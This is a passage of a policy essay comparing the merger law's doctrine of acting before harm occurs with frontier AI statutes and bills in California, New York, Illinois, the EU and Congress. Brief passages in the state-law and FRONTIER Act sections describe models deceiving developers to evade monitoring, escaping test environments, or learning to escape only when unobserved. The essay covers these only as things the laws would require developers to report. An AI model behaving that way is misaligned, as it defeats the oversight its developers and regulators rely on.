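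Judge Walter Mansfield and his colleagues threw out the order. Mansfield held that when companies in a concentrated industry act independently, the Commission needs some sign of oppressive conduct before it can call a practice unfair. That sign could be an intent to harm competition or the lack of any legitimate business reason. Ethyl had begun quoting delivered prices in 1937 for the ordinary reason that customers wanted them, and at the time it was the only producer and had nobody to coordinate with.

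Mansfield also thought the market worked better than the Commission believed. Nalco had sold more than 80 percent of its product at a discount, and by 1979 PPG was discounting 58 percent of its sales. Du Pont and Ethyl competed by offering free equipment and technical help. Federal rules against lead were sharply reducing demand, which was enough to discourage new producers from entering.

The Commission had accepted that it must prove an actual and substantial loss of competition, and the court found that it had not done so. The ruling is therefore not quite a rejection of incipiency, though it is sometimes described as one. A judge who dissented in part agreed that the Commission had failed to prove such a loss and would have left the wider question undecided. Still, the requirement of oppressive conduct applies even where the Commission can prove an effect, so a mere tendency toward such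 an effect would clearly not be enough against companies acting alone and for normal reasons.

Mansfield also complained that nobody could have known how to comply. The Commission allowed 30 days' notice of a price increase but condemned giving a few days more, and could not say when the practices had become unlawful. He wrote that businesses were entitled to "an inkling as to what they can lawfully do". A statute that let a regulator act against "unsafe" models without defining the term would invite the same objection, especially if the regulator condemned a release for a combination of features that were each acceptable alone.

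### Baker Hughes and the word "clearly"

By the time of *Du Pont*, the Supreme Court had largely stopped deciding merger cases. Congress ended most direct appeals in government antitrust cases in late 1974, and the justices have not ruled on whether a merger violates Section 7 since the 1970s. They never overruled *Philadelphia National Bank* or *Von's*, so the appeals courts had to reconcile those cases with *General Dynamics* and *Marine Bancorporation*. The most influential attempt was *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990), from the federal appeals court in Washington.

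A Finnish company, Tampella, wanted to buy a Baker Hughes subsidiary that made underground hard-rock drilling rigs. The merger raised the HHI in the United States from 2,878 to 4,303, which gave the government very strong statistical evidence. But so few rigs were sold each year that a handful of orders could greatly change a company's market share. The buyers were mining companies that knew the product well and collected confidential bids. The trial judge concluded that the merger was unlikely to harm competition, and the appeals court agreed.

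Clarence Thomas, then an appeals judge, set out a form of burden-shifting that courts still use:

1. The government shows that the merger would produce undue concentration in a particular market. This creates a presumption that the merger is unlawful.
2. The companies produce evidence that the statistics give an inaccurate picture of the merger's probable effect. They might point to new competitors likely to enter, or to powerful buyers.
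3. If they succeed, the government must produce further evidence of harm and persuade the judge on the record as a whole.

Under *Baker Hughes*, the companies have to produce evidence at the second step, but the burden of persuading the judge stays with the government throughout. If the evidence leaves the judge evenly divided, the merger therefore goes ahead, whereas Brennan's rule in *Philadelphia National Bank* would block it because the companies have not "clearly" shown it to be harmless. The statute and the evidence are the same, but the public now bears the risk of uncertainty instead of the companies.

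Thomas justified this partly by pointing out that the Supreme Court had stopped using the word "clearly". In *Marine Bancorporation*, Powell had written only that the banks had to "show" that the concentration ratios were misleading. Thomas also objected that if the government needed only market shares to establish its opening case, and the companies then had to disprove harm to a high standard, statistics would decide nearly everything. He therefore rejected the government's demand that the companies prove that new competitors would enter quickly and effectively. But he kept a sliding scale, in which a stronger statistical case requires a stronger answer.

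A less demanding second step makes more sense where the opening evidence is easy to produce and unreliable than where only the companies hold the information that would settle the question. Carstensen and Lande would restore the original rule, and they argue that doing so is the most practical way to revive incipiency. Their proposal requires no new law, because Brennan's wording has never been overruled.

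Congress never weakened the statute. In 1950 it dropped one of Section 7's original tests but kept "may be" and "tend to create a monopoly". The demand for stronger proof came from how judges paraphrase those words. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2004) quoted Section 7 in full when it refused to stop two coal deals in Wyoming, and observed that the section concerns probabilities, not certainties. Yet the judge described the government's task as showing a likelihood that the deals "will substantially lessen competition", where the statute says "may be".

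Richard Posner's career shows how far opinion had moved. He had apparently drafted Brennan's presumption, but in 1990, as a judge, he wrote that the tests under the Sherman and Clayton Acts had "after three quarters of a century, converged". Lande and colleagues cite the remark as evidence of how completely the statute's second clause had been forgotten. Posner still ruled against the merger before him, between two hospitals in Rockford, Illinois, so the law could still stop mergers. But if the two tests are the same, the Clayton Act no longer adds the extra caution that Congress intended in 1914.

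### Six firms into five

The Justice Department moved in the same direction. In 1982, when William Baxter ran the Antitrust Division under President Reagan, it replaced its 1968 guidelines. The new version introduced the HHI. As PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far* explains, it also added a method for deciding which products belong in a market, which the old version lacked. The method is to imagine a single company selling all the products in a proposed market. If that company could profitably raise prices by a small but significant amount, the market is wide enough. If it couldn't because customers would switch to other products, the market must include those products too.

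The Justice Department adjusted the guidelines in 1984, and the two agencies issued their first joint version in 1992, which they revised in 1997 and 2010. Each revision reflected new economic learning and agency practice, according to *How to Think About Horizontal Mergers*, a history of the guidelines by the American Action Forum, a think tank. The table applies the different versions to a merger of two firms in a market of six equal firms. The merger raises the HHI from 1,667 to 2,222 and gives the merged firm a third of the market.

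| Version | When the agencies expected to sue or presumed harm | Six equal firms become five |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Pairs of market shares, from 4 percent buying 4 percent in the most concentrated markets | Ordinarily challenged |
| 1982 | HHI above 1,800 after the merger and up by at least 100 | Likely challenged |
| 1992 | HHI above 1,800 and up by more than 100 | Presumed harmful |
| 2010 | HHI above 2,500 and up by more than 200 | Closer scrutiny, but no presumption |
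| 2023 | HHI above 1,800 and up by more than 100, or a merged share above 30 percent and the same rise | Presumed illegal |

The agencies first relaxed their guidelines for small mergers. Under the 1968 guidelines, a company with 4 percent of a highly concentrated market could expect a lawsuit if it bought another with 4 percent. Such a merger raises the HHI by 32 points, and in 1982 the Justice Department said it was unlikely to challenge a rise below 50. The presumption against larger mergers stayed roughly constant until 2010, but the agencies took on more to prove. From 1992 they asked how a merger would harm competition, either by making it easier for the remaining firms to coordinate or by letting the merged firm raise prices alone. They also asked whether new competitors would enter in time to prevent the harm.

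The agencies also came to count cost savings in a merger's favour, whereas Warren had accepted in *Brown Shoe* in 1962 that stopping mergers might mean higher prices. In 1982 the Justice Department said it would consider claims that a merger would make the firms more efficient only in extraordinary cases. In 1984 it agreed to consider them if the evidence was clear and convincing. That phrase was gone by 1992, and the 1997 revision explained in detail how companies could make such claims.

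In Carstensen and Lande's deliberately simplified account, enforcers and judges believed that most large mergers brought real savings, so they came to allow mergers until a market had only the minimum number of competitors they thought it needed. That left no spare competitors, which Carstensen and Lande want as insurance. Whether the policy was still sensible depends on the size of the savings, which economists dispute.

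### A market for virtual workouts

These problems are hardest in new markets, where past sales are a poor guide and most of the expected competition lies in the future. The Federal Trade Commission tested the law in 2022, when it sued to stop Meta, the owner of Facebook, from buying Within. Within made Supernatural, a subscription app for exercising in a virtual-reality headset. Meta sold the leading headset but had no comparable fitness app.

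The Commission argued that Meta would have built its own app if it could not buy one, the kind of theory Powell had left unresolved in 1974. Edward Davila, a federal trial judge in California, took the theory seriously. He did not require the Commission to wait for the market for virtual reality fitness apps to mature. He accepted that it was a market, although only a few years old, and that it was highly concentrated, with Within holding more than 80 percent of sales.

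Davila then had to decide how likely Meta's own entry had to be. Meta wanted the Commission to supply clear proof, while the Commission proposed a reasonable probability. Davila accepted the Commission's standard but defined it as a likelihood noticeably greater than 50 percent. An appeals court had reasoned in 1981 that "probability" alone means better than even, so a "reasonable" probability must be higher still. But "reasonable" could just as easily lower the threshold, since a reasonable chance of rain usually means less than a probable one. Davila's definition is also hard to reconcile with Lande and colleagues' reading of the dictionaries, in which "may be" includes harms less likely than not.

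The Commission lost under that standard. Meta had the money and engineers to build a fitness app, and some of its employees had discussed adapting Beat Saber, its popular rhythm game. But it lacked trainers and a workout studio, and Davila found the evidence of its intentions inconclusive. He denied a preliminary injunction at the end of January 2023, Meta completed the purchase, and the Commission dropped the case. Because Davila is a trial judge, his ruling does not bind other courts.

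Davila's figure applied only to the chance that Meta would enter. The government also has to show that entry would have improved competition. Suppose Meta had a 60 percent chance of entering, and entry had a 60 percent chance of helping customers. Each prediction passes a "better than even" test, yet the chance that the merger harmed customers is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. Now suppose Meta had a 45 percent chance of entering, and entry was certain to help. The chance of harm is higher, at 45 percent, but the government fails the test because entry was less likely than not. Neither calculation includes the size of the harm.

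The same arithmetic would apply to a rule on dangerous AI capabilities, although no court has had reason to consider it. A released model might cause harm only if a criminal obtained it and could use it, and the target's defences failed. A judge who required each of these steps to be more likely than not would be applying a different test from one who asked how likely the harm was overall. Neither test would weigh a small chance of very grave harm against a large chance of minor harm.

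### The attempted revival

The agencies tried to reverse much of this history in December 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Merger Guidelines* (2023) restored the HHI thresholds of 1992 and added a presumption based on Brennan's 30 percent threshold. The agencies again consider whether a trend toward consolidation in an industry makes a merger more dangerous, and when a company makes a series of acquisitions, they may examine the whole series.

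The final trend rule is weaker than the one the agencies proposed in July 2023. The draft included thresholds of an HHI above 1,000 and rising toward 1,800, and a merger that would add more than 200 points, but the agencies removed them from the final version. In 1968 the Justice Department let companies calculate whether a trend counted against them, but from the final 2023 text they can learn only that the agencies will consider it.

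The guidelines also adopted Powell's two conditions from *Marine Bancorporation* for mergers that remove a possible future competitor. The agencies ask whether the firm had a reasonable probability of entering the market and whether its entry was substantially likely to help competition. Although the guidelines were ambitious, they stayed within the limits the Court set in 1974 on predictions of this kind.

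Critics accused the agencies of reading the old cases selectively. Mondaq's *Still More Suddenly Classic Antitrust Cases from the New Merger Guidelines* points out that the draft quoted a sentence from *General Dynamics* about the government resting its case on small increases in concentration. Stewart wrote that sentence to describe the earlier approach, then explained why the figures were not conclusive. The criticism of the quotation is fair, though the earlier approach was still good law in the sense that nobody had overruled it. *Turning Back The Clock?*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Crowell, said that earlier revisions largely reflected consensus among enforcers, while this one reflected the view of a single administration. It also noted that the guidelines are not law, although judges have relied on them heavily.

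The boldest part of the revival concerned the words "tend to create a monopoly". Lande and colleagues count more than 30 mentions of that clause in the guidelines. They read "tend" broadly and point out that this clause, unlike the one about competition, does not require the effect to be substantial. And since Congress treated monopoly as undesirable without qualification, a company could not defend a merger by showing that it would cut costs.

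They suggest using the second clause, for example, against companies that offer to sell part of the business to cure the problem and then argue in court that the remaining harm is insubstantial. That argument would not help them under this clause. The clause does require movement toward monopoly, however. A merger between two small firms in a crowded market might do too little to create one for the clause to apply, although the three do not fix a minimum market share.

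Judges have so far shown no interest in the second clause of Section 7, which covers mergers that may "tend to create a monopoly." The Justice Department relied expressly on that clause in 2022 when it challenged UnitedHealth's purchase of Change Healthcare, a health-data company. The trial judge ruled for the companies and described Section 7 as concerned "only" with mergers that substantially lessen competition, omitting the second clause. Lande and colleagues found the same omission in decisions from 2024, after the new guidelines had appeared. The argument from the text is strong because courts normally try to give effect to every word of a statute, but a regulator who relied on it today would be asking a judge to do something new.

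### Where the law stands in late 2026

Andrew Ferguson, the second Trump administration's chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, kept the 2023 merger guidelines, though many lawyers had expected the administration to withdraw them. In *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to staff of 18 February, Ferguson (2025) gave stability as his main reason. He wrote that businesses cannot plan around guidance that is "one election away from rescission", and that judges will not rely on guidance that looks partisan. He also considered the 2023 text mostly a restatement of earlier guidelines and decided cases, but left room for later revisions. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, also told his staff that the guidelines remained in effect, according to *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines* by the law firm Vedder. Vedder found the decision somewhat surprising, since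 only Democratic commissioners had voted for the text.

*M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), by ACT, a trade association for app developers, confirmed in June 2026 that the merger guidelines had outlasted the change of administration, and they appear to remain in force. The agencies also apply them to the AI industry. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reported a Commission lawyer's view that they help because the field is so volatile. In that industry, the guidelines address competition among companies and have no bearing on whether a model is safe.

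Two other changes affect how much the guidelines matter. In September 2026 the Commission was bringing its merger challenges only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. Previously it could also try mergers before its own judges, as it did with Procter & Gamble and Clorox. Under the new policy federal judges hear the evidence first, so the three steps of *Baker Hughes* will probably count for more and the Commission's own view of incipiency for less. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, the Supreme Court has also weakened the Commission's independence, leaving it as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department is. Ferguson's commitment to stability therefore depends on the president sharing it.

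The Commission also tried to revive its power over "unfair methods of competition". In a November 2022 policy statement, it claimed authority over conduct that tends to harm competitive conditions, without having to prove that the harm has happened or measure the company's market power. The statement appears to still be in place, but Ferguson's memo doesn't support it because the memo covers only mergers. *Du Pont* is another obstacle, since it remains the last major appeals ruling on the subject. A company that receives a Commission order can ask for review in any appeals court region where it does business, so most large companies can choose the New York court that decided *Du Pont*.

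## What frontier AI laws already require before any harm

Legislators wrote the first laws on frontier models before any model had caused a disaster. Like Congress when it wrote Section 7, they had to decide how much evidence of danger was enough and what officials could then do about it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted laws, and Congress is considering a major bill. Under the state laws and the bill, duties to publish and report begin early, often as soon as a developer has trained a large enough model, but officials need evidence of grave and imminent danger to stop a model. European law fits this pattern less well, as do some details of the bill. None of these laws borrows from merger law, so the comparisons with it are inferences.

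The table also includes SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

| Law | Trigger | Harm and likelihood named | Who must show what | What officials may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | More than 10^26 training operations; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The developer publishes its safety framework and assessments; the state must prove a violation | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
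| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Revenue above $500 million, for frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, as in California | The developer publishes a framework and reports incidents within 72 hours | Seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | Status as a large frontier developer | Catastrophic risk | The developer must also hire an independent auditor each year from 2028 | Enforce the publication, reporting and audit duties |
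| AI Act (European Union) | More than 10^25 training operations, or a European Commission decision | "Systemic risk", with no casualty figure | The developer must rebut a presumption | Demand safeguards, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting (federal bill) | More than 10^26 operations; further duties by revenue and spending | Catastrophic risk, but most incidents count without any harm | The developer reports incidents within 72 hours | Seek fines of up to $1 million per day and court orders |
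| FRONTIER Act, suspension (federal bill) | A finding by the Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent" catastrophic risk | The Secretary must support the order with "adequate evidence" | Suspend the model for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | An "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | The developer must take reasonable care; the state must prove a violation | Seek penalties and court orders |

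### Disclosure in the states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American statute on the safety of frontier models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer that crosses the law's compute threshold must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model. Larger developers must also publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. According to CalMatters' digest of the bill, these larger developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

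An analysis by the California Assembly quotes the statute's definition of catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The statute does not quantify "material", but a risk can be material without being probable. Few people would call a 5 percent chance of a hundred deaths immaterial, yet it falls far short of the better-than-even standard that the judge applied to Meta's purchase of Within. California therefore requires a much lower likelihood of harm than courts do in merger cases, but only when the harm is much graver.

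The harm must also come from a single incident. If criminals used one model in a thousand attacks that each caused $10 million in damage, the total would be $10 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. California's legislature chose to leave out the kind of small, cumulative harms that Congress rewrote Section 7 partly to catch.

SB 53's duty to report incidents applies later than its duty to publish. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only incident reportable before anyone is hurt is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially increases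 catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the state cannot order a developer to hold back a dangerous model. If a company's framework promises not to release a model that can help build a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place, releasing it early would violate the law. The state enforces only the threshold that the company chose.

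Officials might not learn of a violation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which partly answers the objection. Antitrust enforcers are in a stronger position because they can demand documents from merging companies before a deal closes.

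New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes duties close to California's, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). An auditor gives the state a source of information other than the developer's own account, but an audit finding does not stop a release.

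### Two bans on release that failed

Legislators in both California and New York tried to go further. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The ban would not have required the harm to be imminent or more likely than not. Of all the American proposals, it came closest to Section 7, because it would have made a release unlawful because of its tendency toward harm.

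Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. He objected partly that a rule based on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. A crude threshold seems easier to accept when it triggers a duty to publish rather than a ban. After the veto, Newsom set up a working group that recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as the weaker sequel to SB 1047 and an attempt to turn those recommendations into law.

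New York's RAISE Act lost a similar ban. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after agreeing on amendments that replaced most of it with text modelled on California's law. In both states, the governor was unwilling to accept the legislature's ban on releasing a model because of its tendency toward harm.

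### Europe's presumption at 10^25

The European Union's AI Act applies special rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU's market, because of either the models' reach or their "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Unlike the American laws, this definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

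Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes such capabilities when training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change this threshold as technology develops. It can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk after considering factors such as its test results, training data and number of users.

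Article 52 requires the provider, which is usually the developer, to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A company that plans a large training run may therefore have to notify before the run is finished. It may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

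This is a form of burden-shifting, but the company's burden is heavier than under *Baker Hughes*. The European provider has to persuade the Commission, not just produce evidence, which puts it closer to the position of the Philadelphia banks. The provider also has less to lose, because it can still release its model if it fails, subject to the duties in Article 55, whereas a company that fails to rebut a merger presumption loses the merger.

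Article 55 requires the provider to:

- test the model by recognised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it handles catastrophic risk. The second duty, in Article 55, goes further and requires the provider to reduce the risk, regardless of what it promised in its own framework.

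Under Article 93, the European Commission can also act against the model. It may ask a provider to introduce safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The next clause lets it ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and does not mention imminence or a minimum level of harm. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU is therefore the only jurisdiction in the table where the wording of the law could allow a model to be removed from the market because of a tendency to cause harm. In practice, the Commission would have to justify removal as proportionate, which would be difficult if the risk were distant or speculative.

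The Article 55 duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and fine their providers began on 2 August 2026. By late 2026, most leading developers had signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which they can use to show that they comply.

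### Reports without harm in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into three tiers:

1. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report by the time of each release and report critical safety incidents.
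2. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, follow it, register with the government and pay for an annual audit.
3. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

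*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. It also explains why the lowest tier has no revenue test. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, set its thresholds by revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any duties under the draft.

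The federal bill takes its definition of catastrophic risk largely from SB 53, including its thresholds of more than 50 people and $1 billion, but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model might help someone create. Under California's definition, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The federal bill would also cover a model that helps a criminal develop a cyber weapon to shut down a hospital's network, if the harm were large enough. An attack on a single hospital might harm too few people to count.

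The bill's larger change is to drop California's requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury before they count as critical safety incidents. The Canary Institute points out in its commentary that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident would now require no harm. The institute interprets "loss of control" to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, which would mean a federal report within 72 hours even if the escape caused no damage. The bill does not define the phrase, and the institute wants the sponsors to do so.

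According to the commentary, this early trigger carries a danger, because the number of reports would fall whether a developer trained its models not to escape or accidentally trained them to escape only when nobody is watching. Merger law has no close equivalent to this problem, because measuring a market's concentration does not change it.

Early reports are useful only if officials can follow them up. The bill requires them to include little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, though the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. According to the commentary, the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents in an investigation. The verification organisation would have access to top-tier developers' internal records, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident, but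 smaller developers would face no comparable check.

Large developers would also have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. Like the notice that merging companies file, the registration comes in advance, but it covers the company's identity and owners and includes no information about the model. The report on a model can appear on the day of its release, so the government has no waiting period for review.

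### Suspending a model

The bill's Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model on a finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The commentary describes this as the first power of its kind in an introduced federal bill. It would work in stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. No technical assessment is necessary at this stage.
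2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding with its factual basis and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order for further periods of up to 90 days, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

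The deadlines give the Secretary little time. If a developer asks for a hearing on the first day and the Secretary decides on day 30, the provisional order lapses a week later, on day 37. If the developer waits until day 10 and the decision comes on day 40, the 45-day limit applies, and the Secretary has five days to issue a final order. One full written finding can support a suspension of at most 135 days, counting both periods, but there is no limit on renewals. Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per day, and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison. Courts could review a final order, but ordinarily not a provisional one.

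A merger usually doesn't go ahead after a court blocks it, so a mistaken injunction can permanently destroy its benefits. A mistaken suspension would delay a developer by months, though that could still be expensive in a fast-moving industry. The bill limits the harm from mistaken suspensions by having them expire unless the Secretary makes a fresh case.

The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the risk must be present or impending, but the disaster can be years away. A model that today carries a material risk of enabling an attack in 2029 would qualify, so the suspension power would rest on a tendency after all. A court might well reject that reading because it would make "imminent"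 almost meaningless. Stewart raised a similar objection to the Court's use of "incipiency" in *Von's*. If the sponsors mean that the disaster must be close, they could say so in the definition.

The bill also contains a less obvious way to stop a release. Large developers would have to comply with their own frameworks, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce that duty. If a framework ruled out releasing a model with a certain capability until safeguards were ready, a judge could apparently block the release without finding imminent danger. Section 8 would be the only federal means of restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but an injunction for breaking a published framework would rest on a different ground. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might strengthen this route over time, though it would remain weakest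 against developers whose frameworks commit them to little.

### Weighing benefits against disasters

Verification organisations would apply a different test from the Secretary's, assessing whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is close to an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. For example, a model that would bring $10 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing a $200 billion disaster would pass, because the expected loss would be $2 billion. At a 10 percent chance, the expected loss would be $20 billion, and the model would fail.

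Unlike the test in the Meta case, this one takes the size of the harm into account. But it depends on numbers that nobody can estimate well, and the bill does not specify how to value lives or whether a developer's profits count as benefits. A sufficiently useful model could pass despite a substantial chance of disaster.

The benefit test also affects the only mandatory route to a suspension. A verification organisation must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if it determines that the model fails the test "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". If the organisation thought the benefits outweighed an imminent danger, it would have no duty to refer the model. The Secretary could still act, since Section 8 does not mention benefits, but might not hear of the danger in time. For developers below the top tier, the bill does not require anyone to pass incident reports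 on to the Secretary.

### Where the bill stands

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as referred to two House committees the day it was introduced and pending in the Committee on Energy and Commerce. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, was pushing in August for the committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models. His proposal followed a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by 17 September, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. There is no sign that the FRONTIER Act has since become law.

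The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws this clause targets. The Canary Institute warns that if a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, the ban on state rules could remain in force, because the bill does not make the ban depend on the federal rules.

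On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran planned to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, which has a different trigger for stopping a model. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would also have to build the technical means to comply. The two bills would need reconciling, since the FRONTIER Act would reserve action against imminent catastrophic risk for the Secretary of Commerce.

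Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and a provision overriding state AI laws. A duty of care would require developers to take reasonable precautions before any accident, much as SB 1047 would have done. Combined with the power to block models, it could create a federal version of the kind of ban that failed in California and New York. How early the government could block a model would depend on how the final text defined "unsafe".

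## The case for acting early and accepting some false alarms

Most American frontier AI laws let a developer release a model unless officials can show grave danger. Some merger scholars and AI researchers would have regulators step in earlier, accepting that this will sometimes stop something harmless. They reason that harm is hard to predict and sometimes hard to undo.

### One firm more than enough

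In merger law, Carstensen and Lande make the fullest argument of this kind. They say enforcers allow mergers until N significant firms remain, where N is the smallest number that keeps a market competitive, but they would prohibit any merger that leaves fewer than N + 1, or perhaps N + 2. They credit the idea to Neil Averitt, who described it in the newsletter *FTC:WATCH* in 2014.

Suppose enforcers think a market needs four firms, and it has five of equal size. The usual approach would let two of them merge, but N + 1 would not, because only four firms would remain. If the market had six firms, N + 1 would permit one merger and N + 2 would permit none. Carstensen and Lande think most markets need at least five substantial competitors, and would start to worry at an HHI of 2,000 or less, the score for five equal firms (5 × 20²). The 2023 guidelines are already about as strict on paper, since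 they presume harm when a merger reduces six equal firms to five.

One reason to keep the fifth firm is that the estimate of four may be wrong. Nobody can observe how many competitors a market needs, so the number can only be estimated within a range. If the true number is five, a market of four is short of competitors on the day the merger closes. The government let six full-service American airlines combine into three, presumably because it thought three were enough, and fares rose. A simulation of the merger between two discount airlines, Southwest and AirTran, put the average fare increase at less than a dollar, but the actual increases were much larger.

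A firm may also fail. Antitrust authorities did not object as the eight largest accounting firms merged into five. Then one of the five, Arthur Andersen, went out of business after prosecutors charged it in the Enron scandal, and many observers now think the remaining four give large companies too little choice of auditor.

A simple calculation, with invented figures, indicates how much a spare firm can help. Let each firm have a 10 percent chance of failing within ten years, independently of the others. A market that starts with four firms drops below four if any of them fails:

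1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent

A market that starts with five drops below four only if at least two fail:

1 − 0.9⁵ − (5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 8 percent

The fifth firm removes about three quarters of the risk, but it would remove less if firms tended to fail together. Ford's chief executive told Congress in 2008 that American carmakers shared more than 90 percent of their suppliers, and that a rival's bankruptcy could disrupt Ford's factories within days. An extra carmaker that buys from the same suppliers therefore gives poor protection against a rival's failure.

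Finally, a remedy may not work. The agencies often approve a merger on condition that the firms sell part of the business to a buyer that will compete with them. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission reviewed 37 such sales and found that 28 of the buyers were running viable operations in the market concerned. It did not check whether even those 28 sales had preserved competition. In 2015 it let the grocers Albertsons and Safeway merge provided they sold stores in more than 100 local markets. The main buyer went bankrupt, and Albertsons bought back 33 of the stores.

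When many remedies must all succeed, at least one is likely to fail. Carstensen and Lande cite an estimate by the economist John Kwoka that a set of sales covering 80 generic drugs had a 1.65 percent chance of working for every drug. A 95 percent chance of success for each sale would produce that figure, since 0.95⁸⁰ is about 0.0165.

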